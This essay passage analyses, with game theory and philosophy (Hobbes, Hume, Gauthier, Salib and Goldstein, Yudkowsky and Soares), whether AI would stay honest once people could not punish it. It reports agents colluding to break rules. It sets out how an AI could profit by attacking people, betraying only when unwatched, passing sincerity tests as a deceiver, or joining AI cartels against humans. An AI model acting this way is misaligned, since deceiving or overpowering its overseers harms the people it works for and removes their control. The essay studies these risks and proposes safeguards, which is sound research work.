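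Agents can also cooperate to protect each other's misconduct. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents with separate tasks helped one another break the rules, and some lowered their own scores by doing so, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Such sacrifices are puzzling if training rewards each agent only for its own success. OpenAI may have trained these agents with a shared team reward, and they may have kept helping each other when scores were no longer shared. If so, training can produce cooperation that outlasts the reward for it, but this cooperation benefits the agent's teammates rather than the people who set the rules. Alternatively, the agents may have learned to follow instructions from other agents, as assistants in a larger system must, and made sacrifices because another agent asked them to.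 The two explanations predict different responses when another agent requests a sacrifice that helps nobody. An agent that cares about the team's total should refuse, while one that follows instructions should comply.

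## Whether the argument extends to AI that people could not punish

When honesty was the better strategy in these models and experiments, someone could usually stop dealing with a cheat, retaliate or impose a fine. A future AI might become so capable that people could do none of these things. Philosophers discussed the same problem centuries ago, using the example of a person who keeps promises except when it is safe to break them.

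### The Foole and the knave

Thomas Hobbes raised the problem in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). His "Foole" accepts that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but asks why a reasonable person should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them more. He asks this especially about a betrayal that benefits the traitor so much that they can afterward ignore "the power of other men".

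Hobbes answers that a lucky outcome does not make a reckless gamble reasonable. He argues that nobody is strong or clever enough to survive alone, so everyone needs allies, and people will accept a known promise-breaker as an ally only by mistake. A traitor who prospers is relying on mistakes that nobody can count on others to make. Hobbes argues similarly against seizing a throne by rebellion, which will probably fail and, if it succeeds, teaches others to rebel.

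These answers work if people are roughly equal in power, as Hobbes thought they were, but they don't work for an agent that needs no allies and has good reason to expect its rebellion to succeed.

A century later, David Hume described a more careful cheat in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" is honest as a rule and cheats only when he can gain by it without noticeably harming society. Hume admits that it is hard to find an argument that would satisfy such a person. He replies that honest people value their peace of mind, and that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation eventually give in to some large temptation and lose everyone's trust.

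*Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether this answer is fully satisfactory. Peace of mind is a reason only for someone who already dislikes cheating. The point about temptation is stronger, but it depends on human weakness. An AI that calculated better than people do would overreach less often.

### When others can read an agent's character

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even a self-interested agent has reason to be truly trustworthy. He compared agents that keep an agreement only when doing so benefits them with agents that keep fair agreements even when they would gain more by breaking them, as long as they expect their partners to do the same. People's characters are partly visible, so others can often tell which kind of agent they are dealing with, and trustworthy agents get offers that the other kind never receives.

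The prisoner's dilemma shows how visible character has to be. Suppose agents meet only once, with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). Trustworthy agents cooperate with anyone they believe to be trustworthy and defect against everyone else, while knaves always defect. Let x be the share of trustworthy agents, a the chance that two of them recognize each other, and m the chance that one of them mistakes a knave for a trustworthy agent. On average they earn:

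- trustworthy agent: 1 + 2xa − (1 − x)m
- knave: 1 + 4xm

Being trustworthy therefore pays when

a/m > 2 + (1 − x)/(2x).

If half the population is trustworthy, these agents must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognize each other as to be fooled by an untrustworthy agent. If only a tenth is trustworthy, the ratio must exceed 6.5. Even if almost everyone is trustworthy, it must exceed 2.

Gauthier's argument doesn't depend on repetition or punishment, so it can extend to an AI that people could not punish, but only while others can still refuse to deal with it. An AI that could take what it wanted would not benefit from visible character, because it would not need anyone to trust it.

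### Why detection stops mattering

The condition for honesty to pay in a repeated game was

(T − R)(1 − δ) ≤ δq(R − P),

where δ is the continuation probability, q is the detection probability and P is what a cheat earns per round after getting caught. If the cheat then earns at least as much as it did by cooperating, P is at least R and the right-hand side is zero or negative. The left-hand side is positive, because betrayal brings an immediate gain and δ is below 1. No value of δ or q can make honesty pay, and even certain detection is useless.

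Anyone who expects a powerful but selfish AI to behave well has to explain why it would keep gaining more from cooperating with people than from doing without them or taking what they own.

### The case for trade and law

Matthew Barnett imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human, theft or violence would be a poor strategy, because people might shut it down and it would then make no paperclips. If the law let it own property and earn wages, it could buy paperclips instead. Barnett concludes that most AIs with unwanted goals would do best by trading openly, except for a few that valued something like theft for its own sake.

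He gives other reasons for the more distant future, when people could no longer defend themselves. AIs would also rely on secure property, and each would expect newer models to surpass it, so it would not want a precedent for robbing the weak. People would become easier to harm as they lost influence, but they would also be less of an obstacle, so AIs would have less reason to harm them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026), formally models a similar idea as a game between humanity and AI. Each player can either attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

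| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. The payoffs assume that a lone attacker takes everything that survives, that fighting destroys resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that mutual attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates this situation. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer will shut it down or retrain it if it turns out to have the wrong goals. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to act first.

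A law against deleting AIs might not help, because it would benefit AIs only at people's expense. People can profit from the AI's work while it obeys them only if the AI gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Together these shares must exceed 4,000, so there would be too little to share if a lone attacker gained 3,999 instead of 5,000.

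Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without enforceable contracts, a sale is a small prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, since the buyer can take the goods and not pay. If a court can order compensation, each side gets 2 points when only one keeps the contract and 3 when both do, so both do better by keeping it. No court could enforce a promise not to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court standing. But after 1,667 trades at 3 points each, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking.

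That calculation gives distant trades the same value as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but enough discounting makes any number of trades insufficient. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, it is worth 3,000. If the two sides traded once a day, an AI would do better to attack if it saw more than about a 20% chance each year of the arrangement ending, even if it had no other reason to discount the future.

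The model also gives a successful attacker nothing beyond the initial 5,000. If the AI could also earn c points a period on its own, peace would be better only if

(3 − c)/(1 − δ) > 5,000,

which is impossible once c reaches 3. This is again the case of a cheat that earns at least R after getting caught. The exact payoffs are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein stress, but the problem doesn't depend on them.

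Peace isn't the only equilibrium either. If either side expects an attack, it does better to attack too. Let V be the value of continued trade. Cooperation is then better only if the chance that the other side attacks is below

(V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000).

This is 0.1% when V is 5,001, 50% when V is 6,000 and 83% when V is 10,000. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than conquest unless each side is very confident in the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights before they become dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

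### What people could still offer

Trade can continue even if AIs become better than people at everything. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she would give up $500 in billings to do the work herself. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to look after its servers and use the chips for something more valuable.

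The example works because people don't need those chips to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have reason to take the energy and let people starve. An AI may gain more by hiring people than by leaving them idle, but it may gain even more by taking their resources.

The proposal to give AIs rights covers only AIs of moderate power, which could seriously threaten people but would risk heavy losses in a war and could still gain from trade. It makes no claim that rights would restrain an AI that could win a war easily and had nothing to buy from people.

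Between these cases, peace might last while its terms got worse. In an example from their paper, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40% to each. Each side therefore prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, war would be worth 93.1% to the AI, and it would reject any peaceful division that left people more than 6.9%.

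Byrnes has made a similar objection to Barnett, who cites the theory that rational parties can usually find a bargain both prefer to war. Byrnes replies that such a bargain can amount to extortion. In his extreme case, AIs offer people a painless death if they don't resist. He also points out that laws work today partly because most people, including most police officers and judges, sincerely care about following norms. In a society of purely selfish agents, someone would also have to police the enforcers.

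### Promises that people cannot check

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that people can still shut down. It offers them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against accepting because a superintelligence would lose nothing by breaking its word, so it would keep the promise only if it valued promises for their own sake.

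Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI would stay honest with people who could not punish it, because they don't expect training to give AI the distaste for lying that people have. Even human honor has limits, since not every culture expects people to keep promises to strangers, and European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. That history also weakens Barnett's suggestion that AI would leave powerless people in peace because it would have little reason to harm them, since the Europeans wanted the tribes' land.

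Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker AIs might keep deals, especially after training to talk like honorable people. They expect this disposition to fail in a superintelligence, which might feel no more bound by its earlier promises than an adult does by promises made at age four. Results from today's models cannot settle whether this prediction is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about verification is stronger because it applies even to a sincere AI, which people would have to distinguish from a deceiver that gave the same assurances. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people couldn't be sure the tools worked. Their analogy is a used car that costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. Buying it makes sense only if it is more than 80% likely to run, and a dishonest seller who notices that a buyer can't judge cars will bring out a broken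 one.

How good would a test of sincerity have to be? Suppose people release an AI only if it passes. A sincere AI passes with probability a and then gives people a share s of what it gains, while a deceiver passes with probability m and keeps everything. Sincerity pays when

a(1 − s) > m.

Even a crude test could make sincerity the better choice for an AI if people asked for little. If they demand half, a sincere AI must be more than twice as likely to pass as a deceiver. If they demand a tenth and sincere AIs pass 90% of the time, the test has to stop only a little over 19% of deceivers. But if a deceiver could predict the test and pass as often as a sincere AI, an AI would never gain by being sincere, however small the share people demanded. The test would also have to show what the AI would do after it became much more capable.

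### Cooperation through mutual inspection

Agents that could read each other's reasoning would have a way to cooperate even if they never interacted again and neither could punish the other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe work by their institute, MIRI, on programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

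Two FairBots can cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem there is therefore a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate. A program that always defects cannot exploit FairBot, because FairBot will find no proof that the other program cooperates.

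This is the ideal case of Gauthier's argument, in which trustworthy agents always recognize each other and are never fooled by a knave. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences might be able to make deals this way, but people couldn't take part because they can't read an AI's mind well enough. MIRI also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but defects against some that would cooperate regardless of what it did. An AI could similarly keep its promises only to partners that can tell whether it is sincere.

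### Gradual change and rival AIs

If AIs gain power gradually, people might see minor betrayals before any AI could commit a disastrous one. But the agents that betray early would mostly be impatient ones that take small gains while others can still punish them. A patient agent would wait until it could earn nearly as much without people as with them. If people removed every AI they caught, the remaining AIs would be either honest or patient enough to wait, and people could not tell which from a long record of good behavior.

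An expected change in power can also cause conflict, because a side that is stronger now but expects to weaken has reason to attack first. Some scholars call this the Thucydides trap. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids it by benefiting both sides. Yet in their model, peace is an equilibrium only if the trading has no predetermined end. If both sides could foresee when the AI would stop needing people, they could expect cooperation to end then, which would give each a reason to stop cooperating earlier. Uncertainty about the date or the AI's motives could delay this breakdown.

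Salib and Goldstein therefore want to prevent moderately powerful AIs from becoming unbeatable. They suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to buy weapons. People could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI attack, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. If these measures worked, they would keep the payoff from betrayal below the payoff from cooperation. People would have to keep strengthening the measures as AIs improved.

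Other AIs might punish a betrayal that people could not. Suppose a dangerous plan works only if 20 AIs all keep quiet, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports the plan is 88% if they decide independently, but 10% if they are copies that all make the same decision. Real groups would probably fall in between, depending on how similar their training was.

A report also achieves nothing unless someone can and will act on it. Barnett expects AIs to protect people's property because the AIs want their own property respected. Byrnes replies that AIs could gain even more by agreeing to rob people together. Such an agreement would not necessarily threaten the AIs' own property, because a group can respect its members' rights and ignore everyone else's, as a cartel does.

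The experimental evidence so far is mixed. About a quarter of DeepMind's agents acted against cheating, but most of the models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted secret alliances that they recognized as unfair to others. If AIs learned to inspect each other's reasoning, they could form more reliable alliances of this kind, which people would have no way to join.

### What training can select for

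Whether an AI would stay honest after gaining such power depends on why it was honest before. Hobbes also distinguished between motives, and held that people who avoid wrongdoing only out of fear are not just, because they are pursuing their own benefit.

Training under reliable punishment cannot separate these motives. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the usual payoffs apply, so one betrayal gains the agent 2 points and being caught loses it 18. The table shows how much three policies gain or lose per opportunity compared with steady honesty. In the second column, a tenth of the opportunities are unwatched and the agent can tell which ones.

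| Policy | All opportunities watched | 10% unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| **Never betray** | 0 | 0 |
| **Always betray** | −16 | −14.2 |
| **Betray only when unwatched** | 0 | +0.2 |

When developers catch every betrayal, the intrinsic cooperator and the knave behave identically and receive the same reward, so the reward does not determine which one training produces. That depends on other factors, such as the model's earlier dispositions and how easy each policy is to learn.

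Intrinsic honesty can be an advantage when agents misjudge whether they are watched. If a knave mistakes 1% of watched cases for unwatched ones, it loses 0.16 points per opportunity under complete detection. This may be why a simple distaste for cheating was useful to our ancestors, and it resembles Hume's point that knaves overreach. But honesty's advantage shrinks as an agent's judgment improves.

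Patchy detection is worse than complete detection because it rewards the knave. In the second column, the knave earns more than the honest agent unless it misjudges more than about 1.4% of watched opportunities. Developers could secretly check some situations that look unwatched. If they checked more than a ninth of these, betrayal would lose points on average, so training would favor honesty there too. However, an agent might learn to be honest only when the chance of exposure is above a ninth, and an AI that nobody could punish might correctly conclude that it no longer faced that risk.

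Developers could also invent scenarios in which the AI seems to have escaped all control, and lower its reward if it betrays anyone. This would select against agents that betray people as soon as those people seem helpless. An agent that recognized the scenario as a test, or cared only about its reward, could still pass.

Habits of honesty might last after the punishment ends, at least for a while. If the AI is no longer learning, its policy stays the same, though it may still behave differently when it notices that its situation has changed. If it is still learning and betrayal now earns more, the same learning that created the habit will tend to weaken it. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, people cooperated less as they gained experience when no equilibrium supported cooperation, and in Yang and colleagues' market, shops with no memory of past penalties went back to lying.

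Those people had not learned to cooperate under steady punishment, and the shops received no further training, so neither result shows whether a trained habit would last without punishment. Researchers could test this more directly by training some agents where cheating is always detected and others where it is only sometimes detected, then removing all punishment and stopping further training. They would also have to confirm that the agents knew they could now cheat without being punished. If only the first group stayed honest, this would suggest that reliable punishment can create a habit of honesty that lasts after the punishment ends.
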